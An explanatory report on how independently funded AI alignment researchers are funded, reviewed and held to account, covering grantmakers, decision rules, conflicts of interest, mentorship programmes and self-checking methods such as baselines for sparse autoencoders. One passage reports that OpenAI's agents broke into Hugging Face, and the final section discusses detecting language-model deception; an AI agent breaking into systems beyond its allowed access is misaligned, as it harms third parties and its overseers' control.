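# How independently funded alignment research is checked and held to account

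## Who independent alignment researchers are and whom they answer to

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Many of them work for an AI company, a university, a government institute or a non-profit. Independent researchers instead fund their work with personal grants or savings, and have no employer who directs or reviews it. They choose their own problems and post their results on public websites, and no one has a duty to read the results before they post them.

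OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses "independent" more loosely, to mean outside the leading AI companies. A Stanford professor counts under that definition, but the researchers discussed here, unlike the professor, have no dean to answer to.

### One researcher's account

John Wentworth quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received a first grant about a year later. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth, then 29, reported expecting to make about $90,000 that year and never having gone to graduate school. A grant application took about a day to write, and a decision came back in about a month. Wentworth posted most of the work directly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites.

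Wentworth defines independent researchers as self-employed people who decide for themselves what to work on and whether it is worth doing. This excludes people who are self-employed on paper but take their direction from a mentor or an organisation.

Wentworth also argues that alignment needs such people because the field has no agreed way to frame its problems, let alone solve them, and researchers who don't answer to senior colleagues are freer to find a better frame. He compares the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and chose experiments more or less freely. One drawback Wentworth notes is that researchers must spend a lot of time explaining their work. A reader who rejects a researcher's frame also has little else to judge the result by, so the freedom that is the best reason for funding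 people without supervisors also makes their work hard for outsiders to judge.

Wentworth was recruiting and had done well under the arrangement. People whose grants ran out would describe it differently. The practical details are also out of date, as the fund Wentworth recommended most has since closed.

### What an employer supplies

A university or laboratory starts checking its researchers long before anyone reads their papers. Before it hires them, several people look at their earlier work and call their referees. A supervisor or manager can tell them early that a project is going nowhere, and colleagues hear their half-formed ideas. Many laboratories review papers internally before release, and a company will also ask whether publication would give away something it should not. An ethics board rules on experiments that involve people, and a misconduct procedure handles accusations of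 invented data. Promotion usually depends on publication, which gives researchers a reason to submit their work to outside reviewers.

For a researcher on a personal grant, the grantmaker's decision to fund them takes the place of hiring, and the next grant takes the place of promotion. (A grantmaker is a person or fund that decides which applicants get philanthropic money.) They have to find their own colleagues, and strangers give their work little attention. Wentworth warns newcomers that experienced researchers ignore most posts they do not find promising, and advises writing to them directly to ask for comments. A researcher on a personal grant also has no supervisor, internal review, ethics board or misconduct office, unless the researcher or the funder arranges a replacement.

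Institutions can still be unreliable. Supervisors can be absent, and a promotion committee that counts papers encourages researchers to publish many of them. Wentworth complains that universities teach researchers to invent benefits for their proposals, and that nobody later finds out whether those benefits were ever likely. His complaint is about whether research is worth doing, and a department may check that no better than a grantmaker does.

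Quality control means checking whether the work is right and worth having, while accountability concerns whom the researcher must answer to and what happens if the work is poor. In a laboratory, the manager who learns that a result is wrong also has a say in the author's future. For an independent researcher, the person who finds the error and the person who controls the funding are often different, and they may never speak to each other. A stranger may find a fatal error in a forum post with no consequences for the author, because the money is already spent and the author need not reply. A funder can hold the author to account by demanding a final report and refusing a second grant, perhaps without having checked any of the proof.

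### Where the work appears

LessWrong is a public discussion site that began with essays on human reasoning and now hosts a large share of informal writing on alignment. Users post essays and comments and vote on both, and the resulting score is called karma. Its companion site, the Alignment Forum, is limited to alignment research, and only approved members can post there directly. Posts on either site don't need an expert's approval before they go up. This suits work in progress, and it means a finished proof and a hunch can appear in the same format.

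A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before formal review, usually on the free repository arXiv. arXiv's moderators screen submissions for topic and basic form, but not for whether the results are correct. Preprints have abstracts, layouts and references like those of published articles, so readers often cannot tell by looking whether an outside expert has reviewed them.

Peer review is the formal alternative. A journal editor or conference committee sends the paper to a few experts, who criticise it and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. In machine learning this happens mostly at large annual conferences. Reviewers are generally unpaid and seldom rerun experiments. Independent researchers can submit papers like anyone else, but they have no promotion that depends on publishing, and there have been few obvious venues for conceptual work in the style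 of a forum essay. The Alignment Journal is a new attempt to provide one.

### Who pays

For years the obvious place to apply for funding was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of donations that a small group of mostly part-time grantmakers gave out. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in total, or an average of about $43,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026).

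The LTFF closed in 2026, partly because its managers wanted to do other things and other funders had entered the field. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's outgoing lead also cited the difficulty of making unusual grants, including those to individuals. These grants were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and many of them took up disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk. Over time the lead had begun to shape decisions around what the charity could manage. This is a kind of accountability, but it concerns the legal form of a grant, not the quality of the research.

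About $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining money seeds a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Individuals can apply to it for grants that will typically stay below $150,000. Its founders argue that the field has plenty of programmes for developing people but too few organisations able to absorb funding, so a researcher who wants to keep working alone is eligible but probably not the applicant they are hoping for. The change also interrupts outside oversight of the funder itself. Giving What We Can evaluates funds on behalf of donors, and its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that it cannot apply its assessment of the LTFF to a fund with a new team and an altered scope.

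The other $2.8 million or so goes to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through a new platform on which funders share applications and split costs. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The largest pledge was $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on condition that others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was listed as contributing about $5 million. That round's grants have since been decided. Individuals can apply, and Lightcone Commons offers them fiscal sponsorship if their work qualifies as charitable (*Apply for funding*). A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives money on behalf of a person or project without charitable status and takes legal responsibility for how they spend it.

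Tallinn also supplies the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20 million to $40 million across AI and several other causes. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommendations, well above the forecast of $10 million to $20 million. The fund will not recommend a grant to an individual who has no fiscal sponsor. Three of the 2025 recommendations are listed under people's names, with $258,000 for Wentworth's research, $230,000 for David Lorell's and $202,000 for James Payor's, each through a host charity. Together they make up about 2% of the round.

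Individuals do better at Manifund, a website that gives chosen experts, known as regrantors, a budget to hand out on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that its regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by June 2026, including $2.0 million in the latest cycle. Some grants clearly pay for one person's time, such as $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and $38,000 under the heading "General Career Support". Three organisations still received about a third of the latest cycle's money.

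The larger sums go mainly to institutions. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, has given $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient calls for founders to start new safety initiatives. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the next wave of philanthropy, which Coefficient's chief executive puts at roughly $40 billion a year across all causes, depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Money for outside scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with the value of those companies.

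Governments also fund alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million coalition of public bodies, companies and philanthropies. Its first round drew more than 800 applications and led to 60 awards, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute counts its applicants by institution (466 of them), and the three projects it describes at length belong to a non-profit and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about £5.6 million of the total, and states that the gift does not influence the selection process. Awards typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, so even the smallest would exceed the average LTFF grant.

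Companies also give computing time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's own service, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. The credits cover experiments but not living costs, so they help an independent researcher only if someone else is covering those.

### How many there are, and whom they answer to

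The funders' records are a poor guide to the number of independent alignment researchers because they count grants, not people. The LTFF averaged roughly 90 grants a year over its life, and Manifund's regrantors made 146 in the five quarters to June 2026, for a combined rate of about 200 a year. The number of independent alignment researchers among the recipients must be well below that, because both lists include organisations and work on other subjects, and Manifund's also includes repeat grants and travel money. However, people living on savings appear in neither list, and some grants reach individuals privately. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021), for example, records $50,000 for Wentworth that the LTFF recommended to a private funder. These figures are consistent with a total between several dozen and the low hundreds at any one time, but they are not enough to confirm it.

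The field is small, and the same people and organisations often hold several roles in it. Oliver Habryka was a fund manager at the LTFF when it closed. He launched Lightcone Commons and evaluates applications for it, and he also heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Lightcone is the host charity for the 2025 grants to Wentworth and Lorell, so it receives the money for Wentworth's research and also runs the site where his work appears. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone itself in the same round.

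The LTFF had a decent reason for choosing to rely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. It thought full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep knowledge of any one area. But people who know the work tend to know each other. When Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's leftover money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, a commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* replied that the fees were a smaller problem than the fact that many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people giving the money. The commenter thought this was inevitable in a field of this size, and acceptable as long as everyone admits it. An independent researcher therefore often answers to people who are unusually able to judge the work but may have personal reasons to go easy on it.

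## Choosing whom to fund

A grant application may be the only time it is someone's job to decide whether an independent researcher's work is worth doing. Grantmakers often decide before there is any work to look at, so they mostly judge the person and the plan. The LTFF has closed, but it is a good example of how they do this because its managers explained many of their decisions publicly, and some of them now choose grants elsewhere.

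### How the LTFF decided

The fund assigned each application to one manager, who led the investigation and often handled several similar requests. This manager read the proposal, looked at the applicant's earlier work and consulted references. Managers then scored the application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact and a negative score meant the manager expected the grant to do harm. They discussed the application but did not always agree. If they approved it, the charity that housed the fund carried out due diligence, checking legal eligibility and requiring recipients to report how they spent the money.

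Someone at the fund guessed in 2023 that managers wrote out a cost-benefit estimate for only 5–20% of grants. One manager more often compared a proposal with a benchmark, a grant that was only just worth making. If the proposal cost three times as much as the benchmark, the manager asked whether three benchmark grants would do more good. Another had made estimates for whole classes of grants, such as stipends for independent researchers, and then applied rough rules to individual cases. These methods save a lot of time on small grants, but an error in the benchmark affects every comparison the manager makes with it.

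Managers also funded research that they could not fully assess, or did not much like. Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's research, partly on how training shapes an AI system's values. Habryka had never been excited by Turner's choice of topics, but Turner kept getting more out of them than he expected. Habryka thought it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict. The fund also gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, half of a two-year stipend, to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents. Habryka had engaged little with the theory and had found nobody who could explain it simply, so he relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other people's discussions. A grant made on those terms is decent evidence that informed people respect the researcher, but it provides very little evidence about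 whether the theorems are correct.

The fund also used pay as a filter, commonly offering new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Habryka reasoned that much lower pay would lose good people to companies, while higher pay would attract applicants who mainly wanted a salary with little supervision.

A rejection is harder to interpret than a grant, because a funder may turn down good work when money is short. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023 while money became scarcer, and the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. The fund estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the higher bar. The median response time had been 29 days, but one applicant from spring 2023 reported emailing twice in four months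 without a reply. Other small funders also turn away work they like. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications and rejected some good ideas because it ran out of money or could not evaluate them deeply enough.

Most of the LTFF's procedure ended when the fund did. Much of its remaining money goes through Lightcone Commons, which has no committee vote or shared scoring scale. The platform still uses written applications, investigation by people who know the field, and due diligence, all in altered form. It imported the LTFF's live applications, and Caleb Parikh, who headed the LTFF, is one of its evaluators.

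### Averaging and championing

Suppose five managers score two applications. Grant A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and Grant B gets 5, 5, 0, −1 and −2. A fund that goes by the average picks A, which averages 2.0 to B's 1.4, while a fund that backs any grant at least one manager strongly supports picks B, because no manager feels strongly about A. An LTFF manager described the choice between these rules as an open question and hoped to answer it by reviewing past grants on which managers' scores were far apart.

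How well each rule works depends heavily on why the managers disagree. They may be making mistakes. Suppose five managers score each grant, and each score equals the grant's true worth plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. An averaging fund requires a mean score of at least 2, and a championing fund requires at least one score of 4 or more. The averaging fund would approve a good grant, truly worth 3, 87% of the time, and the championing fund would approve it 84% of the time. For a worthless grant, truly worth 0, the rates would be 1.3% with averaging and 11% with championing. Averaging rejects more worthless grants because independent errors tend to cancel, while under championing one mistakenly high score is enough for approval.

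But the two managers who gave B a 5 may know something that the others don't. Suppose each grant like A reliably produces 2 units of value, while most grants like B produce nothing and a few produce 50. A hundred grants like A would produce 200 units. A hundred like B would produce the same amount with four successes, and 500 units with ten. A scale that stops at +5 can't represent a project 25 times as valuable as a decent one, so averaging the scores will tend to undervalue such projects even when some managers spot them.

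Championing therefore produces more large successes but many more failures, and it is worthwhile only if the champions are right often enough. Wentworth argues for independent researchers on the grounds that nobody yet has the right frame for alignment, and the same argument supports championing. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that job and funding incentives work against ambitious safety research. He thanks people who took the risk anyway, including those whose colleagues could see at the time that the work would lead nowhere. In a reply, Buck Shlegeris is less sure that ambition deserves thanks. He thinks that research on reverse-engineering the insides of neural networks has probably been bad for the field, because the people doing it could have done something more useful, and that its air of ambition made the research worse.

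B's low scores also matter because two managers thought the grant would do harm, and under championing their colleagues can still fund it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that the most mistaken of them will. A fund could let any manager veto a grant as harmful, but that manager can be mistaken too, and vetoes would make the fund miss some of the large successes that championing is meant to catch.

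Who the champions are also matters. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* describes the quality of Manifund's regrantors as extremely variable. According to the review, some have exceptional technical understanding but make few grants, and other choices are baffling. The review also says that Manifund doesn't make clear to applicants how hard it is to get money there, or that a regrantor may never evaluate their proposal. An applicant who hears nothing may have failed to find a champion, or no regrantor may have read the proposal.

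### How Lightcone Commons splits the decision

Lightcone Commons is closer to championing, with a limit on what each champion can spend. Applicants describe the project, how they would use the money, who is involved and the practical details, and they can keep revising the application after submitting it. By default, all participating funders and evaluators can read the application, so researchers don't have to rewrite it for each funder. Lightcone Commons warns applicants that these readers may also show it to outside referees.

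Each evaluator then produces a funding order, a ranking of where the next dollar should go if that evaluator were the only source of money. The top project receives money until another dollar would do as much good in the next project, and so on down the list. Funders make similar lists, which can include evaluators as well as projects. For example, a funder might follow one evaluator's recommendations up to a certain sum and then divide the rest between two others.

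Evaluators who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one evaluator has $4 million to allocate and would give a researcher up to $100,000, while a second has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. They pay $80,000 and $20,000 of the first $100,000, and the second evaluator pays the other $50,000 alone. The rule is simple enough for software to recalculate every grant when an evaluator changes their mind. It also reduces the temptation to hold back and let another funder pay.

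Under this system, Grant B would get its money from the two people who love it. Grant A would get money only if someone had enough to fund the grants in the middle of their list. Evaluators and funders cannot block each other's grants on the platform, although Lightcone may decline to process a payment through its own charity or company. Sceptics of B can still argue with its supporters in comments that funders may read, and funders they persuade can send less money through those supporters.

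Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and Lightcone takes another 3%. On a $20 million round, the evaluators' share would be $400,000, or about $57,000 each if split equally among the seven evaluators Habryka first named. The fee is the same whichever projects an evaluator picks, so it gives them no reason to favor a particular applicant. But an evaluator who thought the applicants were weak and advised funders to save their money for another year would lose the 2% fee on that money.

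*Lightcone Commons* tells evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each quarterly round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose process Habryka adapted, has asked evaluators to familiarise themselves with all the applications and has had at least one evaluator investigate each. Habryka dropped both requirements so that evaluators could stick to what they know. This raises the chance that the only person to read an unknown researcher's odd proposal is a member of Lightcone's screening team. The team gives each application initial ratings of one to five stars, along with a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. A commenter asked whether the staff's own criteria would end up influencing where the money goes, which seems a fair worry, since busy evaluators may use the ratings to decide what to read first.

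Funders can also give individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of these grantors pays a researcher $10,000, the first $10,000 that evaluators allocate to that project in the next funding round goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors eventually run out of money unless they anticipate which projects the evaluators will fund. The arrangement rewards agreement with the evaluators a few months later, which is much easier to observe than whether the research was useful.

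Funders can see far more of the evaluators' work than the public can. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see an evaluator's funding order, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* offers funders records of the evaluators' debates to help them decide whom to trust. But explanations are optional, and evaluators can restrict who sees them. The public learns about a grant if the funder or the evaluator chooses to publish it. The LTFF listed most of its grants in a public database and explained some of them at length. However, 52 recipients of grants made between January 2022 and April 2023, worth $1.41 million in total, asked it to publish nothing about those grants.

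### Inexperience and slow results

Many of these grantmakers came from research, software or blogging and learned grantmaking on the job. Linchuan Zhang's first substantial investigation for the LTFF led to a $200,000 grant in early 2022 to the founders of Manifold, a prediction-market website. Zhang felt shaky about the grant at the time and really good about it soon afterwards, but by June 2023 had become more confused about its value, partly because money had become scarcer. The website was running by then and had plenty of users, whereas the value of a new idea in alignment theory may take much longer to become clear.

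The delay makes it hard for grantmakers to learn from their own record. If one champion's risky grants succeed 10% of the time and another's succeed 2% of the time, the better champion still has a 28% chance of having no successes after a dozen grants, and the worse one has a 78% chance. A funder who sees twelve failures can't say with much confidence which of the two backed those grants, even if each success becomes obvious at once.

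Forecasts might have given the LTFF's managers quicker feedback, but the managers historically made no formal ones. Habryka had found that writing useful forecasts about LessWrong's performance took five to ten hours, which is hard to justify for a small grant. Somebody proposed a quicker method, which was to predict whether a trusted outsider would rate the grant at least seven out of ten a year later. Managers would then have learned whether they could predict an informed person's opinion, though that opinion might also be wrong.

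The obvious reply to the complaint about inexperience is that conventional grantmaking sets a low standard. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists among its problems bias, the tendency of past winners to keep winning, and the difficulty of funding risky research. He imagines a fellowship that pays for one year of work and draws 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together, the applicants would spend more working days applying than the fellowship pays for. Applying to small alignment funders takes time too. If each of the 654 applications to Astral Codex Ten took a day, applicants spent about 16 days for every grant awarded.

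Faults in established funding agencies do not show that newer methods are better, and Bak-Coleman criticises both. One US programme, funded partly with $17.25 million of public money, gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to compete for $10 million. He objects that it runs science like a startup accelerator.

A better reply is that a veteran of a national science agency would also have to guess which alignment ideas will matter in ten years, and would probably know less about them. The LTFF chose working researchers as managers for roughly that reason. Long-established funders could still teach alignment funders how to keep records, handle complaints and pass on what went wrong. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspected that the freewheeling style of 2022 was coming back. That year the FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune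 of a cryptocurrency exchange that soon collapsed, let chosen individuals hand out its money. Young asked which of its grants had done the most harm and what Lightcone Commons could do better. Ideally, somebody would already have written down the answer in the four years since.

### When everyone knows everyone

A fund manager who can't follow an applicant's mathematics, as Habryka couldn't follow Kosoy's, has to ask people who can, and they often know the applicant. One LTFF manager wrote that almost all of the fund's grantees were enmeshed in the same community, made up of the overlapping groups of people involved in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and people worried about human extinction. A warm reference from someone in that community may reflect close knowledge of the work, friendship, or both.

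A funder can turn down applicants who have conflicts of interest, as Astral Codex Ten did in some complicated cases. This protects the funder's reputation but can deny a good researcher funding for being well connected. The LTFF leaned towards reviewing such grants after making them. When its managers discussed reviewing a sample of past grants, they said that if the aim was to hold the fund to account, they should examine those with potential conflicts of interest. They later looked for outside groups to do such reviews, but expected that these groups would probably come from the effective altruism movement too.

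METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a rule of thumb for conflicts of interest that would suit grantmakers. Its staff write a full account of any potential conflict, including what the person involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this account would trust the result materially less.

Lightcone Commons would have several potential conflicts of interest to record. Habryka is an evaluator and personally selects the other evaluators, except those whom funders bring with them, and his organisation collects the platform fee. An outsider could reasonably ask who ranks an application from a researcher whose grant Lightcone already hosts, such as Wentworth. Another evaluator, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, helps raise money for Balsa Research, a policy non-profit that mostly studies American shipping law. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026)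 includes both Balsa's appeal for $650,000 and an update on Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz is therefore openly asking donors to give to his own project while also advising donors on where to give.

The platform's best protection is having several evaluators who can, by default, see each other's funding orders. If one of them funded a friend as a favour, rivals with their own reputations to protect would be able to see it. This works less well if those rivals are friends with the same person.

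### Donors with a stake in AI companies

A grantmaker can also be too close to a donor. Coefficient Giving provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, and Asya Bergal chaired the fund while working for Coefficient Giving. A researcher rejected by one could hardly expect a fully independent review from the other. In 2023 the LTFF set out to become more independent, and Bergal announced plans to step down as chair.

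Some of the largest donors also probably stand to gain if the companies that alignment researchers worry about succeed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth invested in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted would have put the chance of such a crash above 10%. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so part of this wealth now has a public price.

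In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, including METR, that wants AI companies to admit outside evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic adviser in the same network. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies had paid for the companies' inspectors. He expects the reply that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold theirs, but he answers that the problem is the structure, which the public has to be able to trust.

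That argument applies strongly to organisations that judge companies. Stan reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Redwood depends on funding from Coefficient, and Moskovitz is a major source of that money. An investor in AI might prefer a mild report. A researcher working alone on the theory of learning agents doesn't report on companies, so a donor with shares has much less to gain by pressuring them.

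The best defense of the funders is their choice of whom to pay. The evaluators of Lightcone Commons include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have called for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. A donor who wanted to protect an investment would be unwise to let them recommend where the money goes. Moving shares into a charity also helps because the donor can no longer keep the gain, although the charity still has more to give away when AI companies do well. Bak-Coleman establishes that the connections exist, and he is right that they affect trust, but he does not show that any funder changed a finding.

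Influence over what gets funded would be much harder to detect. A researcher whose conclusions a donor dislikes gets the same rejection as one with a weak proposal, and neither may learn why. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons may publish their full funding orders, including how much of each recommendation funders paid for. If they all did so, an outsider could at least see which projects ranked just below those that got money.

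## Checking the work before it is published

After receiving a grant, an independent researcher can work for months before anyone else reads the results. Some researchers join a mentored programme, which gives them a temporary supervisor, and others ask officemates, co-authors or an editor to read a draft. These people rarely know how many experiments the researcher tried before one worked, so researchers have to do much of the checking themselves.

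### Mentored programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with roughly 100 established researchers. When surveyed, 24% of its winter 2023–24 fellows said they might otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor. The fellowship starts with 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or online. By default, fellow and mentor meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research, according to *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, an account by one of the programme's research managers. The managers help with nearly everything else, from missed goals to career plans, and meet most fellows weekly.

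A mentor who offers half an hour a week has six hours in total over the programme. That is enough time to notice that a project isn't making progress, but probably not enough to read the code or check a long proof line by line. Some mentors give more time.

MATS also asks fellows for two pieces of work, traditionally a research plan and a poster. To get another 6 to 12 months of funding, fellows need their mentor's endorsement and a good review of this work from reviewers who don't know who wrote it. About 75% of fellows continue. The rest may include people who left for a job, so MATS could be turning down well below 25%. A fellow who is refused an extension because of a weak project can still post the results online.

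SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. SPAR expects mentors to spend 2 to 10 hours a week supervising for three months, and it requires regular written reports from mentees. In 2025 it also expected a weekly team meeting and individual meetings every week or two. This can be far more attention than a MATS fellow gets, but the mentor may be less experienced. SPAR typically looks for mentors with as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Mentors also propose the projects, so they check other people's work on their own ideas. After three months, mentor and mentee choose whether to continue, and a weak project ends if they lose interest.

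Other programmes drop weak projects at different stages. Pivotal Research, a nine-week programme in London with weekly mentor meetings, filters mostly at admission. It admits about 3% of applicants, and in a recent cohort it accepted about 90% of applications for extensions. Apart Research, a non-profit, finds many of its researchers through weekend contests. Its *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes an intermediate stage in which teams spend about two weeks on a blog post and can then spend four weeks on a research proposal. They fill in short weekly progress forms and can book feedback sessions. Apart may invite the teams with the most suitable proposals to a longer fellowship, so it can drop a bad idea before anyone has spent months on it.

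Theoretical work is harder to supervise than experimental work. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a small programme on the mathematics of agents, which the LTFF supported with $60,000. Its organiser paid four fellows for about 1,000 hours of work in total and could not keep up with the technical side of four separate projects. After three months the fellows had produced explanatory posts and two small original results, but nothing the organiser thought worth turning into a paper. An experimenter can often train a small model and test a hypothesis in that time. A theorist with little to show by then may be stuck or making normal progress, and a mentor who can't follow the mathematics will struggle to tell which.

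### Whether supervision improves the research

MATS has published unusually detailed figures about itself, and they suggest that its reviews of research plans are a weak guide to how well fellows later do. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares reviewers' scores for these plans with mentors' later ratings of the same fellows. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly, the correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. With the 72 fellows in the first cohort, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.23 about one time in twenty. The scores were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published.

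The reviewers may have been judging something real that mentors overlook, such as whether the project would reduce risk from AI, or they may have been close to guessing. MATS could test this by having two reviewers score the same plans separately. If the reviewers agreed with each other but not with the mentor, their scores would at least reflect something about the plans. Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect standard. MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in them, so a mentor who likes a fellow tends to rate everything about them highly.

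Publication counts look better, but selection could explain much of the success. In one cohort, 26 of 42 fellows later published at least once. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses statistical models based only on information from before the programme. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the models ranked the one who published higher roughly three times in four. That figure is probably too high, because the models were tested on the same fellows used to build them. Still, some of these people were likely to publish anyway. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 or so applicants on a waiting list. Following up the waitlisted applicants who never got a place would give a rough idea of what similar people achieve without the programme.

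Fellows report that the programme had modest effects on the quality of their work. In an earlier survey of former fellows, 68% had published alignment work during or since the programme, most commonly a LessWrong post. Only 8% told MATS that the programme had made their publication's quality "much higher".

The organisers of AI Safety Camp, which forms teams around a research mentor, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tracked 101 participants and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Arb judged that the camp had plausibly changed the careers of eight. Arb declined to assess the quality of the research because doing so was too difficult. The study is decent evidence that the camp recruits researchers, but it doesn't show whether the camp catches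 their mistakes.

### Officemates, co-authors and editors

Sharing an office provides a less formal kind of supervision. LISA, a London workspace for AI safety researchers, houses Pivotal's fellows and has hosted those of PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from other disciplines into the field. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* quotes a fellow who called working there an improvement on working from home or in an office without alignment researchers. A colleague at the next desk can spot a bad assumption on the day someone makes it. But the quote is only one fellow's opinion of the office, and nobody seems to have measured how many errors it prevents.

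Co-authors have a stronger reason to read carefully, because their names are on the paper. But they tend to share its assumptions and want it to succeed. John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell both believed a proof of theirs until two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, found an invalid step.

Researchers without colleagues can ask for an editor. LessWrong pays one to comment on drafts, free for users with at least 100 karma and usually within about a day. In *PSA*, the editor, Justis, offers anything from typo fixes to "sanity checks" and can follow most technical submissions. However, many requests are for proofreading or clearer language, according to *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users*, so a post can come back much easier to read but with its central error uncorrected. The karma requirement also excludes some newcomers, who are the least likely to know anyone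 else to ask. They can use AI review services, but they still have to decide which objections are right.

### What a researcher can check alone

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any of a language model's internal features are linked to deception. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each component corresponds to something a person could name.

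Before looking at the data, the researcher should write down the claim and what would refute it, so that it is harder to redefine success later. For example, the claim might be that a feature is more active when the model lies than when it is honest, for several kinds of lie. It would be refuted if the length of an answer distinguished lies from honest answers at least as well as the feature did.

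The next check is to compare the method with a simple baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with random baselines. The trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability, which would have looked like a success if reported alone, but the baselines scored 0.87. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

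Simple methods can also clearly outperform more complex ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data in which the true features are known. Ordinary linear classifiers, trained directly on the activity, detected those features with an average score of 0.974 out of 1, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The classifiers had the advantage of training on the right answers. For deception, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared autoencoder features with a model's ordinary activity and found no clear improvement overall. The features helped some detectors in one setting, which involved pressure to give harmful answers. A researcher who had tested only that setting might have reported a general success.

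The researcher should then repeat the experiment with different random seeds, models and datasets. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, and a different seed can give a noticeably different result. Publishing only the best seed's result would defeat the purpose of repeating the experiment. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good example. It reports averages over five named seeds on four text-classification datasets and includes a baseline of 20 randomly chosen features.

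It also takes care with held-out data, the examples set aside for the final test. It removes test texts that also appear in the training data, and when it divides the training data to tune its classifiers, it selects features afresh in each division. If researchers instead choose the 20 best features using all the data and then test them on part of it, the test answers have already influenced which features they chose.

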